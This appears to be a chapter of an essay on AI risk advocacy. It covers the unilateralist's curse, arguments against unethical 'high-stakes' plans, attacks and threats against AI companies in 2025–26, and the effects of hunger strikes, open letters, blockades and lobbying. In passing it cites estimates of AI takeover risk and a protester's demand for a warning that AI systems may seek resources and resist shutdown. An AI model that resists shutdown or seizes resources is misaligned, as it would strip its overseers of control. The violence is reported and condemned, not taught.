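Even if every advocate counted these harms honestly, harmful plans would still go ahead too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any one of many people can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about a plan decides for all of them.

In the model, each of N people wants to carry out a plan only if it would do good. The plan's true value is V, which is negative if the plan is harmful. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and the errors are independent and average zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

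- One person mistakes a harmful plan for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V).
- At least one of the N people makes that mistake with probability P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose a plan is mildly harmful, any one of 10 people could carry it out alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 20 people, it is 88%.

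Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. As the group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates gets more accurate, but the highest estimate tends to overshoot by more, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to ten people's estimates of one plan rather than one person's estimates of ten plans.

The curse does the most damage when nobody can undo the act. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Reversible acts do harm too, because people waste effort undoing them and the damage may spread before anyone notices it.

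Physicists faced a similar situation in 1939. Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. He could not have kept the secret for long by staying silent, since Szilard and others had noticed the same thing.

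The curse applies to the campaign if several advocates could approach the same statesperson and one clumsy approach would spoil her view of all of them. If only one advocate has access to her, the curse does not arise, because there is no group whose most optimistic member might act.

### Remedies, and the cost of a veto

The simplest remedy is for the people who could act to share their information and reasoning before any of them acts. This may settle the disagreement, but they often don't know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act.

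An advocate who can't consult the others can still correct for them by asking what a plan would be worth if everyone else who considered it had decided against it. Experienced bidders at auctions make a similar correction. They offer less than their own estimate because the winner is usually the person who overestimated the most. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where the values of plans and the errors in judging them both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, they should go ahead on any estimate above 0. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, for one above 1.

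Few people can do that calculation about a real plan, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest letting the group decide while its members keep their own opinions. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias and cut the 65% in the example to 10%. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

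Group decisions can also fail in the opposite direction. If every member has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for all of them, and good plans get blocked as often as harmful ones went ahead when any member could act alone. The treaty itself faces this danger. If ten governments all had to ratify a good treaty and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty would fail 65% of the time.

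This table shows the percentage chance that each plan goes ahead under four rules, for a group of ten who judge independently.

| Rule | Harmful plan, which each member has a 10% chance of approving | Good plan, 90% | Good but strange plan, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 65% | almost 100% | 89% |
| Three must approve | 7% | almost 100% | 32% |
| Six must approve | 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.6% |
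| Anyone can veto | almost 0 | 35% | almost 0 |

Requiring three approvals stops most harmful plans and hardly any obviously good ones. But all the rules that restrain harmful plans also block most plans that are good but strange, and a good long shot is likely to look strange. Voting can't fix this, because a good plan that 20% of people approve looks much like a harmful plan that 10% approve. Only better information can tell them apart, which is another reason to share a personal insight early.

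Bostrom and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Much that we now call progress began with people who ignored their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record counts against their argument.

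They have three replies. We may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. The vote could also include people who can't act themselves, and the public might well have backed Ellsberg. Finally, people in the past may have been far too obedient for other reasons. The curse would then have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, but that wouldn't make it harmless today. The first reply is plausible, but nobody has counted the failures. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse affects people who take their own estimate at face value, not everyone who acts alone, and that those who know how fallible they are will act more cautiously.

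Something like the three-approval rule seems a reasonable compromise for the campaign, provided that some of the approvers would be harmed by a failure. A policy group that has spent years building a relationship with the statesperson's office is a better judge than three friends who want a treaty and whose approvals may amount to one opinion.

### When the stakes seem to excuse anything

Some people argue that, because AI might kill everyone, even a slight improvement in the odds of survival would justify plans that deceive or injure others, including sabotage or worse. Yudkowsky rejected this argument in his 2022 post "Death With Dignity". He argued that desperate people judge unethical plans so badly that they often do harm where they expect to help. In his view, thinking that you have found an exception is a sign that you are one of the people who can't judge.

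In the discussion under the post, one reader asked about Hail Mary plans that people had ruled out as too risky. Yudkowsky was more cheerful about plans that "don't explode when the passes fail". A reader's suggestion of standing for election in a small district, and giving up after one or two attempts of a month or two each, comes close to meeting that standard. If it fails, the main loss is a few months of the candidate's time.

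Other readers wanted to go further. One thought people should break moral rules for an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Another, who hoped to buy time by using mass propaganda to halt chip production, admitted to being poor at judging chances below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that this meant doing the bad thing and almost certainly dying anyway. He added that such schemes hurt the reputations of people doing useful work, who would be needed if things turned out better than expected.

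One critic suspected that people often cite unintended consequences as an excuse. He argued that people who dislike breaking rules can stop looking for further effects once they find a bad one, and never admit that they are following a rule rather than weighing the consequences. Another reader thought a drastic trade might be worth considering if it secured the whole future, but not if it gained three years.

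Extreme stakes don't excuse everything, even if only the expected consequences matter, because they multiply a plan's harm as well as its benefit. Suppose the author of an unethical plan believes it raises humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, which would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that people in this position are right only 30% of the time about whether their plan helps, and that when they are wrong, the plan does as much harm as they expected it to do good. The plan then loses 32,000 lives on average. With a thousand times as many lives at stake, the expected loss would be a thousand times larger. The plan becomes worthwhile only if its author is right about whether it helps more than half the time.

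The 30% is invented, and the critic is right that people should look for good side effects as hard as for bad ones. People also misjudge whether lawful work helps or harms, as Dickens thinks they did with much past safety research. But unethical plans are harder to check. The people making them usually have to keep them secret, so they can't ask colleagues for a second opinion, and anyone ready to carry one out is probably the most optimistic of the people who thought of it. Many people would refuse to kill or deceive whatever the result of the calculation, and Yudkowsky's argument gives those who do calculate a reason to refuse too.

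### Violence and threats since late 2025

Morgan recounts that in November 2025 a co-founder of Stop AI walked out of a planning meeting, apparently because he thought the group was softening its message. He later came back and asked for access to the group's money. When the group refused, he hit its leader, Matthew Hall, several times in the head. Hall says the man told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The man apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he then disappeared and missed a court date.

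A member of Stop AI warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Members of the group say they know of no specific threat. He was still missing in July 2026, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

Stop AI publicly described the incident and restated its commitment to non-violence, and PauseAI condemned the man's actions and said it had no connection with him. An adviser to Stop AI also asked activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Stop AI had already begun to talk about jobs and surveillance as well as extinction. Since the incident, it has worked on how members support each other, with advice from people in the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Other members had to deal with the consequences of one man's break with the group, although they had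 done nothing to cause it.

The most serious attack came on 10 April 2026. Investigators say that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. He allegedly carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Nobody was hurt.

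He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis. In June the police were looking for a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

The suspect had only loose ties to organised groups. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a CNN report (Duffy, 2026), found that he had posted in PauseAI's Discord server, which anyone can join. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the group said yes. PauseAI, which condemned the attack, said he was not a formal member.

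Other incidents are harder to connect to AI risk advocacy:

- On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor while he and his eight-year-old son slept, and left a note reading "No data centers". The councillor had supported a data centre that residents opposed because of its water and power use and pollution. The police had made no arrest by late October.
- On 12 April a passenger in a car fired a shot near Altman's home. The police booked two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, a charge that doesn't require any motive. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) nevertheless counted it as an attack by opponents of AI.
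- On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report, say that it ended without violence or an arrest.
- In November a South Korean man told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would blow up the company's headquarters. The police found no explosives and closed the case, and he had apparently been joking out of frustration with its answers, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*.

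Threats about data centres are much more common than threats about extinction. A CNN investigation described in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* found that police in dozens of American communities responded to more than 100 reports of such threats in a year, and that the threats hardly ever led to violence.

McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, studied the attacks on Altman and the councillor for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to a summary of the study in Exame, *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but there was no sign of links between the attackers or of a coordinated campaign. Neither attack killed anyone, and two attacks in one month are too few to show a trend.

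### Has the violence done lasting damage?

Critics of AI safety groups quickly used the attack on Altman against them. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, argued that mainstream talk about AI safety can feed extremism when it loses its nuance. Part of its evidence was that the suspect's document quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei. That is weak evidence against campaigners in particular, since Amodei heads an AI company.

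OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he softened his view of Lehane after reading the full interview. Altman called much of the criticism sincere and valid, and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics.

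Police attention may be a more serious harm. Sledge and Biddle obtained a document showing that Philadelphia police scan social media for posts against AI data centres (*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, 2026). According to ynet, state officials in Colorado and California sent out warnings in April and June about anti-technology extremism and AI-related grievances. In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*, a strongly critical programme, Hedges and the journalist Daniel Boguslaw discuss federal reports that use the same category. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the company is doing its own monitoring. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology violence, warns in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) against treating legitimate concerns about technology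 as a security threat.

None of this proves that the April attacks caused the monitoring. Protests against data centres were spreading anyway, and they would probably have drawn some police attention without any violence.

The public hasn't obviously turned against the cause. In a CNN poll in September, almost nine in ten Americans said they were more worried than excited about the growing number of data centres, though that doesn't show whether they trust AI safety groups. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed their joint statement three months after the attack. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University who studies social movements, told CNN that radical outbursts can make moderates look more credible. This is one form of the radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. He said this about a week after the attack, so he was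 drawing on the history of other movements.

No one can yet separate the effect of the attack from everything else that happened in 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people a new reason to worry about AI. ControlAI records its meetings with lawmakers and has published a count through March 2026, the month before the attack. If it published how many meeting requests lawmakers accepted in the months before and after the attack, other advocates could see whether lawmakers had become less willing to meet. Those figures would not capture police monitoring, which may continue long after lawmakers have forgotten the attack.

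## What hunger strikes, open letters and other long shots have achieved

Peaceful long shots are as hard to evaluate as the attack on Altman, because so much else happened at the same time. It still helps to ask of each one what people tried, what they demanded, what they gave up, what followed, and what would probably have happened anyway. For most of these cases, the answer to the last question is a guess.

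### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had helped found Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began his own outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him.

Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop at once and repair the harm they had done. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), he and Trazzi were asking each company to halt if the others did the same. That is much easier to agree to than halting alone, since a company gives up nothing until its rivals agree.

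Trazzi fainted after about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued for a while, but the London strike ended before Reichstadter's, which lasted 30 days.

Several news sites covered the strikes, but Morgan reports that neither company responded. Both kept developing AI, as they almost certainly would have without the strikes.

The strikes may have had a larger effect on the strikers. Six months later Trazzi helped organise a Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic, which called on Amodei to commit publicly to a pause. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* put the crowd at nearly 200, while Transformer put it between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. If the hunger strike turned him into an organiser, that was a real result, but he was already worried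 enough to starve himself and would probably have found another way to campaign.

A hunger strike takes up little working time. The policy job in the running example averts 1 in a million over 24 months, so one month of it averts about 0.04 in a million. A striker who inspires one other person to do a month of equally useful work makes up for the lost month. The harm to other advocates' work could easily be larger. The 1,000 advocates in the fiasco example together avert 500 in a million each year. If a strike made politicians take them slightly less seriously, and their work lost 0.1% of its value for one year, the loss would be 0.5 in a million, or 12 times the value of the striker's month.

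### Could the 2025 strikes have worked?

In a forum discussion of Reichstadter's strike, one commenter suggested that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by attracting public attention, since people may take a cause more seriously when they see somebody suffer for it. The commenter ruled out coercion and thought attention very unlikely, because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public issue and Anthropic was not the best-known company to target. The commenter expected the strike to reach only people who already agreed, and thought it looked closer to self-harm than to protest.

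The commenter was right that the hunger strike had little power to coerce Anthropic. Hunger strikes put most pressure on a target that is responsible for the striker, as a government is for its prisoners. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man sitting on the pavement, and it would have given up a great deal by stopping AI development.

The forecast about attention was less accurate. Business Insider and The Verge have many readers outside the AI safety community, and Waite (2025) interviewed the London strikers for Dazed, a British youth culture magazine, in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*. But coverage shows only that editors found the story interesting. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers became more worried about AI or started to think that worried people were odd.

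### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares began trading. He had already demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that his main demand is that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement. He published eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them.

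Four are political:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The text would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being shut down, and mention the Hugging Face break-in.
- Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
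- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within its borders.

He would also end the strike without a victory if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours.

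Announcing stopping conditions is good practice for a long shot, and Callender's health limits could save his life. He has talked of going 40 days or more, and the ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lasted 46 to 73 days. But another of his conditions is finding a better use for his time. He decides that himself, and after weeks without food he may not be the best judge.

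His attitude to personal risk also affects how big a sacrifice the strike seems. He told Marketplace that he now crosses the road in front of oncoming cars, because saving 10 seconds is worth a 1 in 100 million chance of being hit. If being hit means death, that trade breaks even for someone with about 32 years left to live. A man of 22 can normally expect more than 50, so the trade makes sense only if he thinks AI will probably cut his life short. If the odds were really 1 in a million, it would make sense only for someone with less than four months left.

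A hunger strike looks more worthwhile to someone who believes catastrophe is likely and close, because preventing it would matter more and the striker would have less future health to lose. Anyone who overestimates the danger will therefore overestimate the benefit of a strike and underestimate the harm to the striker.

Callender expects the strike to work through publicity, because he thinks a fast of 40 days or more would make Anthropic look bad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. The product warning is the condition Anthropic could most easily meet, and the company had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI might end humanity. But giving every customer the same warning would hurt the company much more than a paragraph in a legal document, and one striker is a small source of bad press for a company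 that had just completed a record share sale.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment. Callender was still there on 2 December, the tenth day, according to Pho, so none of the eight conditions had been met. If Anthropic puts up the warning, he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

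The strike may appear to succeed in California because of political events it did not cause. Callender has asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom and request a special session of the legislature on recursive self-improvement. But Newsom had published a report on AI safety on 18 November, five days before the strike began, and a separate grassroots campaign is asking him on its website (AI Special Session, *Newsom*) to call a session to turn the report into law. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that by 25 November Newsom was saying he was ready for a special session if legislative leaders were willing, and that he wanted new AI rules within 30 days. California was also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

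If the session happens, Callender will deserve at most a small share of the credit. The session probably wouldn't end his strike either. Newsom's report would let the state cap automated AI research once that research creates a material risk of catastrophe, but recommends against an immediate cap.

### Blockades and interruptions

Stop AI has tried to physically obstruct OpenAI. Its members were already facing criminal charges over protests in 2024 when they chained the doors of the company's headquarters in February 2025 and sat in front of them until police removed some of the protesters. KQED reported that the offices were closed because it was a Saturday. One leader said through a bullhorn that a company that admits its product could kill everyone should not exist.

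The blockade had almost no immediate effect on OpenAI's work, and even on a weekday it would have delayed some employees by only a few hours. The consequences for participants were much greater. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, went to jail. She was believed to be the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

Prosecutions can bring protesters more public attention than the protest itself did. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office walked up to Sam Altman during a live event and served him with a subpoena in the Stop AI case. This drew more notice than many of the blockades had. But the protesters couldn't have counted on it, and the attention doesn't show that anybody changed their mind about AI.

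Members of Pull the Plug, a British group of about 300 members that started in early 2026, have tried a less demanding kind of disruption. In September one of them made a speech from a chair at a London AI conference, which got 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the Washington Post. A few weeks later four members interrupted a dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They unfurled a banner, shouted, and left with a video when people wrestled them out.

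The conference speech took minutes and probably reached more people than most blockades. A like is a very weak sign of support, but the blockade of an empty building seems to have achieved nothing that a speech could not, apart from showing that its participants would risk jail. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, thinks direct action such as blocking roads is "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

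### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI.

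Signing took a minute and carried little personal risk for most people. The institute, however, had to remove several fake signatures in the first days, and some researchers who study the present harms of AI accused it of distracting the public with science fiction.

No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk himself launched a new AI company, xAI, a few months later. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was describing the company's existing plans, so it would be wrong to count this as a pause prompted by the letter. He also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance.

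The letter probably did more in politics. Members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law wrote in April that they agreed with its core message, though not with its more alarmist statements, and asked world leaders to hold a summit on AI. Britain held one that November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Politicians would have taken an interest in AI without the letter, because ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever by early 2023, but the letter may have given them a reason to think about extinction as well as more immediate problems such as cheating in schools.

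It would be unfair to call the letter a failure only because nobody paused. It called for something no company would do alone, and it achieved some of what a more modest letter might have asked for. But anyone who judges a long shot by its side effects should also count the bad ones, and companies may have learned from this letter that they could ignore such appeals without consequences.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

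Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, the sixteenth day of Reichstadter's hunger strike. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development worldwide by international agreement.

The book made the New York Times bestseller list, the clearest measure of its reach. That is a good result for a book on this subject, but a nonfiction book can make the list with several thousand sales in a week. Sales also don't show how many buyers finished the book, agreed with it or did anything afterwards. Many of the first buyers had probably followed the authors for years.

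In April 2026 Transformer used a version of the book's title to sum up what a radicalised young man might believe, without needing to mention the book. Transformer covers AI for people who already follow it closely, so this is better evidence of the book's reach within the field than outside it.

The book took months to write, and MIRI put much of its effort into promoting it. It may also harm other advocates. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. That is plausible, but the same objection would apply to almost any honest statement by someone who believes the danger is that great.

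Governments have not stopped AI development or signed a treaty of the kind that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, would have made the same case in interviews and articles without it, as he did in 2023 when he called for a worldwide shutdown in *Time* magazine. The book's own contribution was to reach readers who would never have met the argument otherwise. Nobody has counted these readers, though someone could by surveying buyers.

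### Was the employees' letter a long shot?

*Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter of July 2026, looks like the most successful of these efforts. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed it, including the head of Anthropic. The organisers spent little more than the time it took to collect names, although junior employees who signed before their bosses did may have worried about their jobs.

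The letter was a long shot when it was organised, despite the support it later received, because the organisers didn't know how many people would sign. The closest precedent was an open letter of June 2024 that asked AI companies to protect employees who raise safety concerns. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind signed it, some of them anonymously. An organiser who based a forecast on that letter would have expected a few dozen signatures, or perhaps a few hundred.

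Even so, collecting signatures was at most an ambitious plan. Open letters are an ordinary method, a letter with 200 names would still have been useful, and the organisers asked for so little that a supporter of rapid AI development could sign. The long shot was the letter's underlying aim of getting the US government to back tools for slowing AI down. By early October Donald Trump was saying he wanted AI companies to "self-police", although some of the companies were asking for federal and international rules.

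Several later developments fit the letter's aims. Thezvi's *AI #197* describes two essays by Amodei titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the second of which set out what he thinks AI legislation should contain and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. OpenAI agreed to allow at least some form of embedded outside evaluators.

But Amodei signed the letter in July, presumably because he already agreed with it. The same worry could have led him both to sign it and to write his essays. The letter may have made it easier for him to speak, since a chief executive who calls for restraint takes less of a risk when 1,200 people in the industry have already done so. Or it may only have revealed how many people had changed their minds. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month, which makes the letter's effect even harder to judge.

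### How outside events changed recruitment

Marketplace credits the break-in, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher and the alarming estimates of other insiders with bringing AI risk into the national conversation. PauseAI's recruitment figures are consistent with this. They come from a Guardian report of early October 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reprints the report, and srednja.hr's Croatian article *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits the newspaper.

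| Period | New volunteers per week |
|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face incident | about 50 |
| After it | about 100 |
| The week of Jacob Coxon's warning | 681 |

The first figure is calculated from the report's statement that sign-ups doubled to about 100. Coxon, the Anthropic researcher, had warned on leaving that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

No hunger strike or blockade has a comparable figure, though that may only be because nobody published one. Some of the 681 people may have joined because of the protests PauseAI held in Paris, London and Berlin that same week. Signing up also takes only a minute, and a volunteer is useful only after turning up several times.

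Turnout at protests hasn't risen nearly as fast. Stop the AI Race drew up to about 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and about 150 in November, after it, though by then it was also holding rallies in some 20 other cities. In London, turnout was growing months before the break-in, so something else was already increasing support. A PauseAI protest there in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people, and a joint march with Pull the Plug in February 2026 had about 300 at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

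No campaigner caused the break-in or would have wanted to, but Coxon chose to resign and to say why in public. His warning resembles a long shot because he gave up a job for an uncertain effect on other people's opinions. It seems to have recruited more volunteers in a week than the break-in did in a month. He could have that effect because he had worked at Anthropic, whereas a stranger making the same prediction outside the building would have been seen as just another protester.

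He also spoke while the break-in was still recent news, which made a warning from an insider easier to believe. We can't tell how many people would have listened a year earlier.

The results of such moments depend partly on which organisations exist at the time. People who read about Coxon and wanted to help could join PauseAI because it already had a website, local groups and people to answer e-mails. Without PauseAI, most of those 681 people would probably have worried for a few days and then gone back to their lives. The surge also depended on the alarming event, since PauseAI would otherwise have gone on recruiting about 50 people a week.

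Timing matters for the treaty campaign in the same way. Using the earlier figures, the chance that the statesperson agrees and a treaty follows is about 4% in a favourable political climate and 0.04% in a hostile one. The campaign's corrected value is about 8.5 in a million in the favourable climate and 0.09 in a million in the hostile one, which average to 4.3 in a million.

The policy job is worth 1, so the campaign is better only in the favourable climate. An advocate who knew the climate in advance could campaign when it was favourable and take the job when it was hostile, for an average of about 4.8. That is only slightly more than the 4.3 from always campaigning, because knowing the climate adds only the job's modest value in the hostile half. But an advocate gives up little by keeping the job and preparing a campaign that is ready to start when the climate improves.

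A favourable climate is hard to recognise. A jump in PauseAI's sign-ups shows that more citizens are worried, but the campaign depends on whether governments are willing to sign an agreement. In the autumn of 2026, public worry and government willingness were moving in different directions, at least in Washington.

### Why seven cases can't give a success rate

An advocate might try to estimate the odds of a new long shot from these seven cases: the two strikes of 2025, Callender's strike, Stop AI's blockades, the pause letter, the book and the employees' letter. None has achieved its demands, although the two latest still may.

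Seven failures rule out very little. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all seven would fail less than 1% of the time, so we can be fairly sure that these methods don't usually work. But all seven would fail about 6% of the time if each had a 1 in 3 chance, and almost half the time if each had a 1 in 10 chance.

The record provides almost no evidence about plans as unlikely to succeed as the advocate's. The first estimate of the campaign's chance of bringing about a treaty was 1 in 500. At those odds, seven failures in a row are 98.6% likely, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. It would take about 1,500 failures, with no success, to make a rate of 1 in 500 look doubtful, and about 35,000 to do the same for the corrected estimate of about 1 in 12,000.

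The seven cases aren't independent either. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi, and the political climate that defeated one effort in 2025 also worked against the others, so together they provide less evidence than seven separate experiments would. They are also too different to share one success rate, since a demand for a product warning and a demand for a worldwide halt to AI development don't have the same odds.

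Publicity distorts the record as well. Suppose people try 1,000 long shots, each with a 1% chance of success, and newspapers report 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Readers will hear about 9 successes and about 50 failures, and conclude that long shots work about 15% of the time. In AI risk advocacy, publicity may instead make long shots look less successful than they are. A hunger strike makes the news whether or not it works, while a quiet conversation that changes a company's policy may never be reported. If a researcher at the San Francisco picnic later persuades a colleague to delay a risky training run, lists of successful long shots won't include the picnic.

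The hardest problem is deciding what to count as a success. Altman's 2023 remark about GPT-5 looked like a success but wasn't, and a special session in California might look like one for Callender. A count of demands met would not include the pause letter's possible influence on the 2023 summit, which may have mattered more than anything the strikes did.

Early steps, such as volunteer sign-ups, are easier to count than final results, and advocates hold some of the data. PauseAI could ask each new volunteer what prompted them to join, which would separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of the protests in the same week. It could also publish its weekly sign-ups for September 2025 to show whether they rose during the hunger strikes and the launch of Yudkowsky's book. Only the strikes were under way in the first two weeks of the month, and the two then overlapped for two weeks.

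## Choosing between quiet influence, mass campaigning and disruptive protest

Recent strikes, letters and blockades all aimed to change what governments and companies do, but they relied on different people to bring about that change. Quiet influence means persuading the few people who make the decisions. Mass campaigning means building so much public support that politicians suffer politically for doing nothing. Disruptive protest means getting in the way until people take notice. Most groups use more than one of these strategies, but a person with two years to give usually has to choose one.

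### Persuading the people who decide

Quiet influence works through meetings, advice and draft laws, and through advocates who take jobs alongside officials. The best recent case for it is Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this work, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

Segerie thinks governments already know of useful measures, such as outside testing of AI models and mandatory incident reporting, and lack only the will to enforce them. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. By mid-2026, 39 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most mental tasks. He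 counted only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt their own interests.

He also cites an estimate of what stronger political will could achieve. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and about 19% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt's earlier estimate for the agreement was 7%, so his figures have changed a lot. But the 26-percentage-point reduction is five times what the advocate in the running example assumed a treaty would achieve.

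Segerie blames part of the problem on his own field, which he says rewards research and neglects persuasion. The director of an advocacy group in Washington estimates that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in 2025, about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The estimate depends on where one draws the line between the two jobs. It is close to the three-to-one figure Dickens cites, though the two may rest on the same count.

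Whether the field has too few advocates depends on how much each kind of work matters, as well as on the ratio. Suppose 1% more researchers would help as much as 1% more advocates. That is about two researchers or half an advocate, so one new advocate would do as much good as 3.6 new researchers. If 1% more researchers helped 3.6 times as much as 1% more advocates, the next person would do equal good in either role. Segerie would like to see one advocate per researcher, or even three, but by this reasoning three is right only if 1% more advocates would help three times as much as 1% more researchers.

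He doesn't expect much from any single meeting. He notes that in the best studies of doorstep persuasion, a ten-minute conversation shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a barely noticeable change. A minister's chief of staff with twenty other priorities is unlikely to shift more in half an hour, so he wants policymakers to hear the same message several times from independent people. In the treaty campaign, the advocate estimated a 10% chance that the statesperson would agree after a serious hearing, but the chance is probably lower after one hearing with no follow-up.

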